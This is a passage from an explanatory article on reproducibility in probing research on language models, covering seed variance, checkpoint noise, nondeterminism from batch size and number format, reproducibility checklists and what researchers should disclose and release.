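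Models of the training phases, fitted to the weights of smaller Pythia versions, could identify the two bad runs, but they needed at least 120,000 of the large model's 143,000 steps to make a reliable prediction, so they can't replace training the large model. The models in this set are also much smaller than those most probes are used on. OLMo 3 7B is about 17 times the size of the largest one.

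### A smaller benchmark

Testing on fewer items shortens evaluation but not training. It hardly helps with Liu and colleagues' Submodel probe, which takes three minutes to evaluate, but it could help with natural language autoencoders, which take far longer to evaluate.

Every run still varies in all the usual ways, but scores differ more on a smaller test set because the chance differences on individual items that Jordan measured have a larger effect. Suppose a two-class probe has a 20% error rate and an underlying seed standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Jordan's formula predicts an observed standard deviation of 1.1 points on 5,000 items and 1.7 points on 500. The larger figure applies to comparisons of single runs on the same 500 items. Before applying it to the full benchmark, the researcher should subtract the variance due to the test set.

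Researchers can also drop whole datasets, as Stacey and colleagues did when they repeated ProbeDrift's tests of one probe on a reduced benchmark. This leaves seed variation on the dropped datasets unmeasured.

The choice of items matters as well as their number. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on 300 questions from ARC Easy, a science test, varied less between checkpoints than scores on a machine-written benchmark with 30,000 questions.

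### The last checkpoints of one run

Researchers can also use variation between checkpoints as a proxy for seed variation. They save the probe's weights at several points near the end of its training, test each copy and calculate the standard deviation of the scores. This requires no extra training, and testing 20 copies of the Submodel probe would take an hour. These are checkpoints of the probe, unlike the base-model checkpoints that Liu and colleagues used for their zero-shot tests.

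Heineman and colleagues tested the idea on language models with about a billion weights. They trained ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, which took 23,000 processor hours. For each benchmark, they compared the relative spread of the final checkpoints' scores (the standard deviation divided by the average) with the spread across runs. They summarized each comparison with R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. R² was 0.82 for initial weights, 0.86 for data order, and 0.95 for the comparison with checkpoint noise over a whole training run.

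These figures describe differences between benchmarks. Benchmarks whose scores vary a lot between checkpoints also tend to vary a lot between seeds, so checkpoint noise is a good guide to which benchmarks are unreliable. The correlation doesn't mean the two standard deviations are equal. If seed noise were three times as large as checkpoint noise on every benchmark, R² would be 1, but anyone who used checkpoint noise as σ would set the threshold for a real difference at a third of the correct value.

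Heineman and colleagues judge 20 checkpoints enough to estimate the noise to within 20% on 34 of 39 benchmarks and averages. They checked this against sets of 30 checkpoints that included the same 20, which makes the agreement look better than it would with new checkpoints.

All the checkpoints of a run share the same initial weights and most of the same training. If the learning rate falls towards zero, the last checkpoints become nearly identical even when another seed would have produced a different result. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between sets of answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between seeds levelled off at about 0.5 after roughly 10,000 steps, while each run's answers kept moving closer to its own final answers.

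Restarting from a late checkpoint captures a little more of the variation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used single runs for its experiments but repeated the last 10% of one baseline run with three separate sets of data. The average score over ten tasks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, although scores on a commonsense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. The repeats shared the same initial weights and first 90% of training, so 0.1 probably underestimates the variation between full runs.

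For a probe, checkpoint noise is most useful as a warning. If the gap between two designs is no larger than the noise within one run, the claim that they differ needs more evidence. A larger gap could still come from the seed, particularly on new data.

### Spending three extra fits

Suppose a researcher has trained probes A and B once each and can run only three more fits. To claim that A's method beats B's, they should divide those fits between the two methods. If both methods have the same seed variation, the options compare as follows.

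| Total runs of A and B | Standard deviation of the difference in averages | Gap needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.41 σ | 2.8 σ, with σ from another study |
| 4 and 1 | 1.12 σ | 3.6 s |
| 3 and 2 | 0.91 σ | 2.9 s |

Here s is the standard deviation calculated from the repeats of both probes. Dividing the fits between the probes lowers the required gap by almost a fifth compared with using them all on A. It also gives a rough check on whether B is as steady as A. The last threshold is no lower than the one for single runs, but it no longer depends on a σ taken from elsewhere.

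Liu and colleagues' comparison with the linear probe doesn't need the fits, because the gap is 0.208. The gap between the 16-layer and full Submodel probes is only 0.016, so seed variation could change that conclusion. Three fits would take at most 7.5 hours. If the gap stayed the same, the difference would pass only if s were below 0.0055, which is near the bottom of the range Zhang and colleagues measured. If it didn't pass, the researcher could report that the two designs are too close to separate.

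To support a claim that A's method transfers to new data, the researcher should use all three extra fits on A, since the natural comparison is often an untrained baseline that needs none. Each fit should use a new sample of training examples, because Cho and colleagues' transfer scores varied widely when only the split changed. The researcher then tests all four probes on every new dataset.

With four runs, the 95% margin on the average is 3.18 × s/√4, or about 1.6 s, where s is the standard deviation across runs. Stacey and colleagues' middle-layer probe had a standard deviation of 0.10 on science questions after training on a different task, which would give a margin of 0.16. That is narrow enough to show that an average score of 0.29 is above chance. Four runs are weaker evidence about the next probe someone trains, because a method that often fails could still succeed four times in a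 row.

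## What to disclose and release so that others can check a single run

A researcher who cannot run even three extra fits can still let other people check the one run. They can recompute the reported scores from the trained probe or its saved outputs, which tests the claim about that probe. They can also retrain from the data and code to produce a new probe, which tests the claim about the method. A release that allows only one of these checks leaves the other claim unchecked.

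### Files for recomputing and files for retraining

Each row of the table assumes that the files in the rows above it are also available.

| Files released | What another person can do | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's output and the correct label for every test item, with the scoring code | Recompute scores, error bars and item-by-item comparisons | Whether the reported numbers follow from the outputs |
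| The probe's weights and the exact version of the base model | Produce the outputs again, and test the same probe on new data | The claim about the trained probe |
| Training code, settings, labels and data split | Fit the probe again with other seeds | The claim about the method, for these labels |
| Code and prompts for generating the labels | Repeat the whole study | The claim about the method, including the labels |

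Saved outputs take up very little space. For Zhang and colleagues' probe on Qwen3-14B, the file would need 31,332 lines, one for each test claim. With such a file, readers can bootstrap the test items or compare two probes item by item, which they can't do with a published average. For example, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.916 on HumanEval, which has 64 test problems. If half of these count as successes, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.04. Readers of the results table have to guess that share, but they could calculate it from the 64 saved outputs and their labels.

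The weights are small too. Zhang and colleagues' 25 million weights would take up about 100 megabytes at four bytes each. Anyone using them also needs to know which layer and token the probe reads, how to scale the activations, and what threshold turns an output into a warning. If the researchers standardised the activations using averages from the training set, someone without those averages will get different outputs.

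Releasing the probe's weights lets other people run tests that the researchers did not think of. Kale and Vishwanath's comparison of attacked conversations with clean ones, for instance, needs only a finished probe and new data. Recomputing the original score is a more limited check because it repeats any mistake in the design. If test items leaked into the training set, the recomputed score will still match the published one.

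Two studies from 2026 come with unusually detailed releases. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained linear probes on successive checkpoints of a language model to see when it begins to represent moral content. The release includes the code, the datasets, the command for each experiment and an output file for every checkpoint. The paper also prints a checksum of the main dataset, a short code computed from the file that changes if any character is altered, so readers can confirm that their copy is the one used in the study. The documented output files give the accuracy at each layer but not the probe's answer to each sentence, so readers who want to know which sentences it got wrong have to train it again.

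*When the next byte's type is fixed* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) studies language models that read text byte by byte. The release includes a script that checks the paper's numbers against the stored results, which catches copying errors. Zúñiga also warns that readers cannot recompute every result from the release, partly because it leaves out the 1.9-gigabyte training corpus. The accompanying notes list the affected results, so readers know about the gaps before they start.

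Most releases are simpler. For example, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz link to a repository of data and code, and Liu and colleagues link to their code. Since the OLMo checkpoints are public, other groups with enough computing power can retrain Liu and colleagues' probes.

### Why the same seed may not give the same probe

Retraining with the published seed often doesn't reproduce the original probe, and the simplest reason is that the seed didn't control all the randomness. Reblitz-Richardson used seed 42 for the data splits but lists the seed for the probes' initial weights in the headline runs as "unset (system entropy)". Someone who repeats those runs will get the same split but different initial weights. Reblitz-Richardson therefore promises only a match "within seed variation".

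Even with every random number generator seeded, results can differ because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Software for graphics processors often splits long sums differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of inputs it processes together. Deterministic mode, a common software setting, makes a computation repeat exactly at a fixed batch size, but the results can still change with the batch size.

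The number format matters as well. Float32 uses 32 bits per number, while float16 and bfloat16 use 16 and are faster. Float16 has rounding steps eight times finer than bfloat16, but bfloat16 can hold far larger numbers.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much these differences affect probes. Khatri planned 864 probes, covering three base models, two tasks (judging film reviews and detecting spam), three number formats, four layers, four token positions and three probe designs. In float16, Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded the format's maximum of 65,504, which made the results meaningless. Khatri excluded those cases, leaving 768 probes.

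Khatri trained each probe once, with seed 42, on activations computed at batch size 4 in one format. Khatri then tested it, with its weights fixed, on activations computed at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in each available format. For probes that read the last token of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and in 74% of the comparisons it did not change. Accuracy changed by up to 2.35 points for probes that read text the model was generating.

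Accuracy doesn't reflect some changes, because a newly wrong answer can cancel out a newly right one. Khatri therefore also ran some of the probes on pairs of runs that differed in batch size or format, and counted how often each probe's answer changed.

| Token the probe reads | Answers that changed | Where the generated text matched | Where it differed | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
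| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

At the 20th generated token, nearly nine times as many answers changed as the average change in accuracy would suggest. Most changed because the base model had generated different text. The model always chose its most probable next token, but when two tokens were almost equally probable, a rounding difference could reverse their order, and the rest of the text then diverged. With bfloat16, changing only the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs and the 20th for 25%. With float32, changing the batch size altered no tokens and none of 201,960 probe answers.

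These results show roughly how closely a recomputed score should match the published one. If a probe reads the prompt and its accuracy differs from the published figure by several points, numerical differences are an unlikely cause, and a different data split or a missing scaling step is more plausible. This tolerance may not carry over to harder tasks, where more examples lie close to the probe's threshold, or to commercial systems with much larger batches.

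The same effect can change training labels that come from sampled answers, like those of Liu and colleagues. Regenerating the answers at a different batch size could produce different text, and so different labels, even with the same sampling seed.

Khatri did not try other seeds and points out that the study therefore has no baseline for judging whether 0.47 points is large. Khatri did train and test all the probes again with the same seed and the same stored activations, and the accuracy matched exactly in all 7,776 combinations of probe and test condition. A fixed seed and stored activations can therefore be enough to reproduce a small probe's results exactly.

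Small differences can build up more when training a larger model. Vera Zúñiga trained a 12-million-weight design with three seeds, and the models got 70.9% to 72.3% of final answers to mathematics problems right. Retraining two of them with the same seeds, on the same type of graphics card, changed their scores by −3.3 and +7.1 points. The standard deviation is 0.7 points for the original three runs and about 3.5 for all five. Khatri also cites earlier studies in which this kind of numerical variation during training changed results about as much as a new seed did.

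Researchers can sometimes repeat a large run exactly, as Thomas found, but they can't count on it, so a seed is a poor substitute for the weights. If the weights are lost, researchers may be unable to recreate the one probe that the paper describes.

### What conference checklists ask

Several large conferences require authors to complete a reproducibility checklist. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, authors must state whether the paper gives error bars or similar information for the experiments behind its main claims. Under the checklist's guidelines, they should name the source of variation that the error bars capture, such as the data split, the initial weights or the whole run, and make clear whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. Under limitations, they should consider how far their claims extend if they used only a few datasets or runs.

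In a separate question, NeurIPS asks how much compute each run and all the experiments together used, and whether the full project used more than the reported experiments did, for example on preliminary or failed runs. The answers can reveal unreported runs. If one fit takes two hours and the project used 400 hours of fitting, readers know that the researchers could have chosen among many results.

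ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language processing, asks in its checklist whether readers can tell if a reported figure is a maximum, an average or the result of a single run. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence asks whether the paper states the number of runs behind each result, reports variation as well as averages, and explains how the authors set the seeds.

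The AAAI question about the number of runs is the hardest to answer well without disclosing that there was only one. At NeurIPS, an author who trained once can truthfully answer "Yes" to the question about error bars by resampling the test items. That is acceptable if the paper says the bars come from resampling, but someone who reads only the answer could think they also cover variation between training runs.

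Some evidence suggests that checklists change what authors report. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed more than 10,000 checklist responses from language-processing conferences and found signs that papers reported summary statistics, settings and computing used more often after the checklist was introduced. But the responses are self-reported, and an author can answer "Yes" to a question about error bars without having chosen the right ones.

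### What four papers tell their readers

Liu and colleagues answered "No" on error bars on the grounds that aggregated metrics need none. This reason is weak, because averaging over six benchmarks divides the error from each one by six but doesn't remove it. If the standard error on HumanEval is about 0.04, that benchmark alone adds an error of about 0.006 to the average, and the other five add more. The gap between the 16-layer and full Submodel probes is only 0.016. The compute needed for repeat runs would have been a better reason, since NeurIPS gives it as an example of an acceptable one. Readers could then have used the number of runs and the time per fit to judge whether repeats were feasible.

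Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026) give intervals in *Decoupling Perception from Description*. They trained CGTime, a language model that answers questions about time series such as weather or electricity records. It reads the output of a frozen encoder, much as an activation oracle reads activations. On 2,000 test questions, CGTime scored 0.288, compared with 0.244 for GPT-5.4-nano, the best of the other models. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.022 to 0.065.

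The paper says that these comparisons pair the models' scores on each question, so a reader can tell that the interval covers variation from the choice of questions but not from retraining CGTime. Readers can also use the interval, which implies a standard error of about 0.011, to calculate how much seed variation the result could withstand. If CGTime's score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of more than about 0.02, a lead of 0.044 would no longer be significant at the 5% level as evidence about the method. On questions about several variables at once, where the lead is 0.080, the limit is about 0.04. Feng and colleagues promise to release the trained model, the code and the benchmark, so other people should be able to check this model's lead and measure the variation between training runs.

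Readers can use Reblitz-Richardson's list of seeds for a different kind of check. The paper compares when four kinds of probe first reach 70% accuracy as the base model trains. The probe for single morally loaded words reaches it at step 1,000, the one for sentiment at step 2,000, and the one for grammar at step 6,000. The fourth probe has to combine several words to judge whether an action is moral, for example to distinguish lying to protect someone from lying to humiliate them. It reaches 70% at step 5,000, averaged over four seeds. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that this ability appears before grammar.

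The results for individual seeds make that conclusion doubtful. The four seeds reached 70% at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000, so two of them got there after the grammar probe, which was run only once. The paper states that it has not measured how much the grammar result depends on the seed. It also reports that three extra seeds for the fourth probe took about 50 minutes on a laptop. The grammar dataset is about the same size, so three more runs of that probe would probably have taken about as long. Publishing the individual results and the running time makes this weakness easy to find and fix.

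Vera Zúñiga's paper shows how to report a result that the author does not want readers to rely on. Byte-level models save computation by grouping bytes into patches, and the paper compares rules for where each patch begins. In a pilot, a probe helped choose those starting points while a 12-million-weight model was training. A rule written beforehand would count the pilot as promising if the model got at least 60% of final answers right and needed at most 1.70 bits per byte. The model got 73.5% right and needed 1.614 bits per byte.

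The paper nevertheless says that the pilot "is not a test". The pilot used only one seed, and its model trained on different hardware from the comparison models and started more patches than they did. The text also contained symbols, such as equals signs, that make this kind of rule work well. Vera Zúñiga planned a test with three seeds but did not run it, and she lists it with the other work not done. From these details, readers can see what the pilot would have needed to become evidence about the method.

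Readers can't verify that the rule came first, because the records that date it are in a private repository, as the paper acknowledges. Posting the rule or its checksum publicly before the run would have let them check. A rule also constrains researchers only if they report when they break it. Before paying for a larger study, Vera Zúñiga required each run of a smaller study to beat a rival by 10 points. One seed missed by 0.3 points and the larger study went ahead anyway, which the paper discloses.

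### Whether candour leads to rejection

The NeurIPS checklist addresses the worry that disclosing "we trained each probe once" gives reviewers an easy reason to reject a paper. It says that the conference instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, and that answering "No" to a checklist question with a good reason is not normally grounds for rejection. It adds that a limitation may do the paper more harm if the authors leave it out and reviewers discover it.

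Reviewers might not follow an instruction, and it cannot remove the underlying problem. If a paper claims that one method beats another based on a 0.016 gap between single runs, a reviewer can fairly reject the claim for lack of evidence without questioning the author's honesty. But a paper that reports the same experiment and omits the number of runs might get through because the reviewer doesn't know there was only one per method.

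Magnusson, Smith and Dodge found that submissions with more "Yes" answers had higher acceptance rates at conferences. We can't tell from this correlation whether "No" answers hurt a paper or careful researchers both do better work and have more to report. Vera Zúñiga's current version corrects or withdraws many claims from the first one, after an independent review found overclaiming. This frankness doesn't settle the matter either, because the author had no plans to submit the paper anywhere and so had little to lose.

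The fear is therefore reasonable, but hiding the number of runs is a bad response to it. It is better to make a claim that one run can support, such as "This probe scores 0.79 on these benchmarks, and here are its weights." Reviewers may still find the result uninteresting, but they have no reason to ask for more seeds. Authors who want to claim more can help reviewers make a reasonable request by stating how long a repeat would take. Asking for two more 2.5-hour fits is fair, but asking for another month of labelling may not be.

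### A short list of disclosures

Six disclosures cover most of what a reader needs. Each one helps to reveal a particular error.

- The number of training runs for each result, including discarded ones. This exposes results that leave out failures. In Vera Zúñiga's study, one of three runs of a small model never learned. Leaving it out raises the average share of correct final answers from 3.6% to 5.4%. The higher figure describes a successful run, but someone who trains the model once may get a failure.
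- How the researchers chose the seed. This exposes a lucky seed, whether they picked the best of several or tuned all the settings under one seed, as Zhang and colleagues did.
- What the intervals cover. This exposes error bars that describe the test items but accompany a claim about the method.
- What the researchers tuned, on which data, and how many settings they tried for each method. This exposes scores inflated by choosing a layer or threshold on the test set, and comparisons in which only the new method had careful tuning.
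- The cost of one repeat, with data collection and fitting listed separately. This exposes the claim that repeats are too expensive when only the labels are.
- The files released, and any results that people cannot recompute from them. This exposes gaps between what the paper reports and what others can check.

All six fit into one paragraph. The example below describes an imaginary study that compares a new probe with two baselines.

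> We trained each of the three probes once, with seed 0, which we chose before the first run. We also discarded one run of the new probe because of an error in the data loader; that run scored 0.74. The 95% intervals come from resampling the 1,400 test questions. They do not include variation between training runs, so they apply only to these three sets of weights. We tried 12 combinations of layer and learning rate for each probe on the development set and used the test set once. The new probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.78 and 0.61 for the baselines. We do not claim that the new probe is better than the closer baseline, because another seed could reverse a difference of 0.01. Collecting the labels took 60 hours on one graphics card, and fitting the new probe again would take 3 hours. We release the weights, the scaling values, the output and label for every test question, the data split,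 and the code for training and scoring. We do not release the stored activations, which take up 8 terabytes, but we give the base model's version, the batch size and the number format needed to compute them again.
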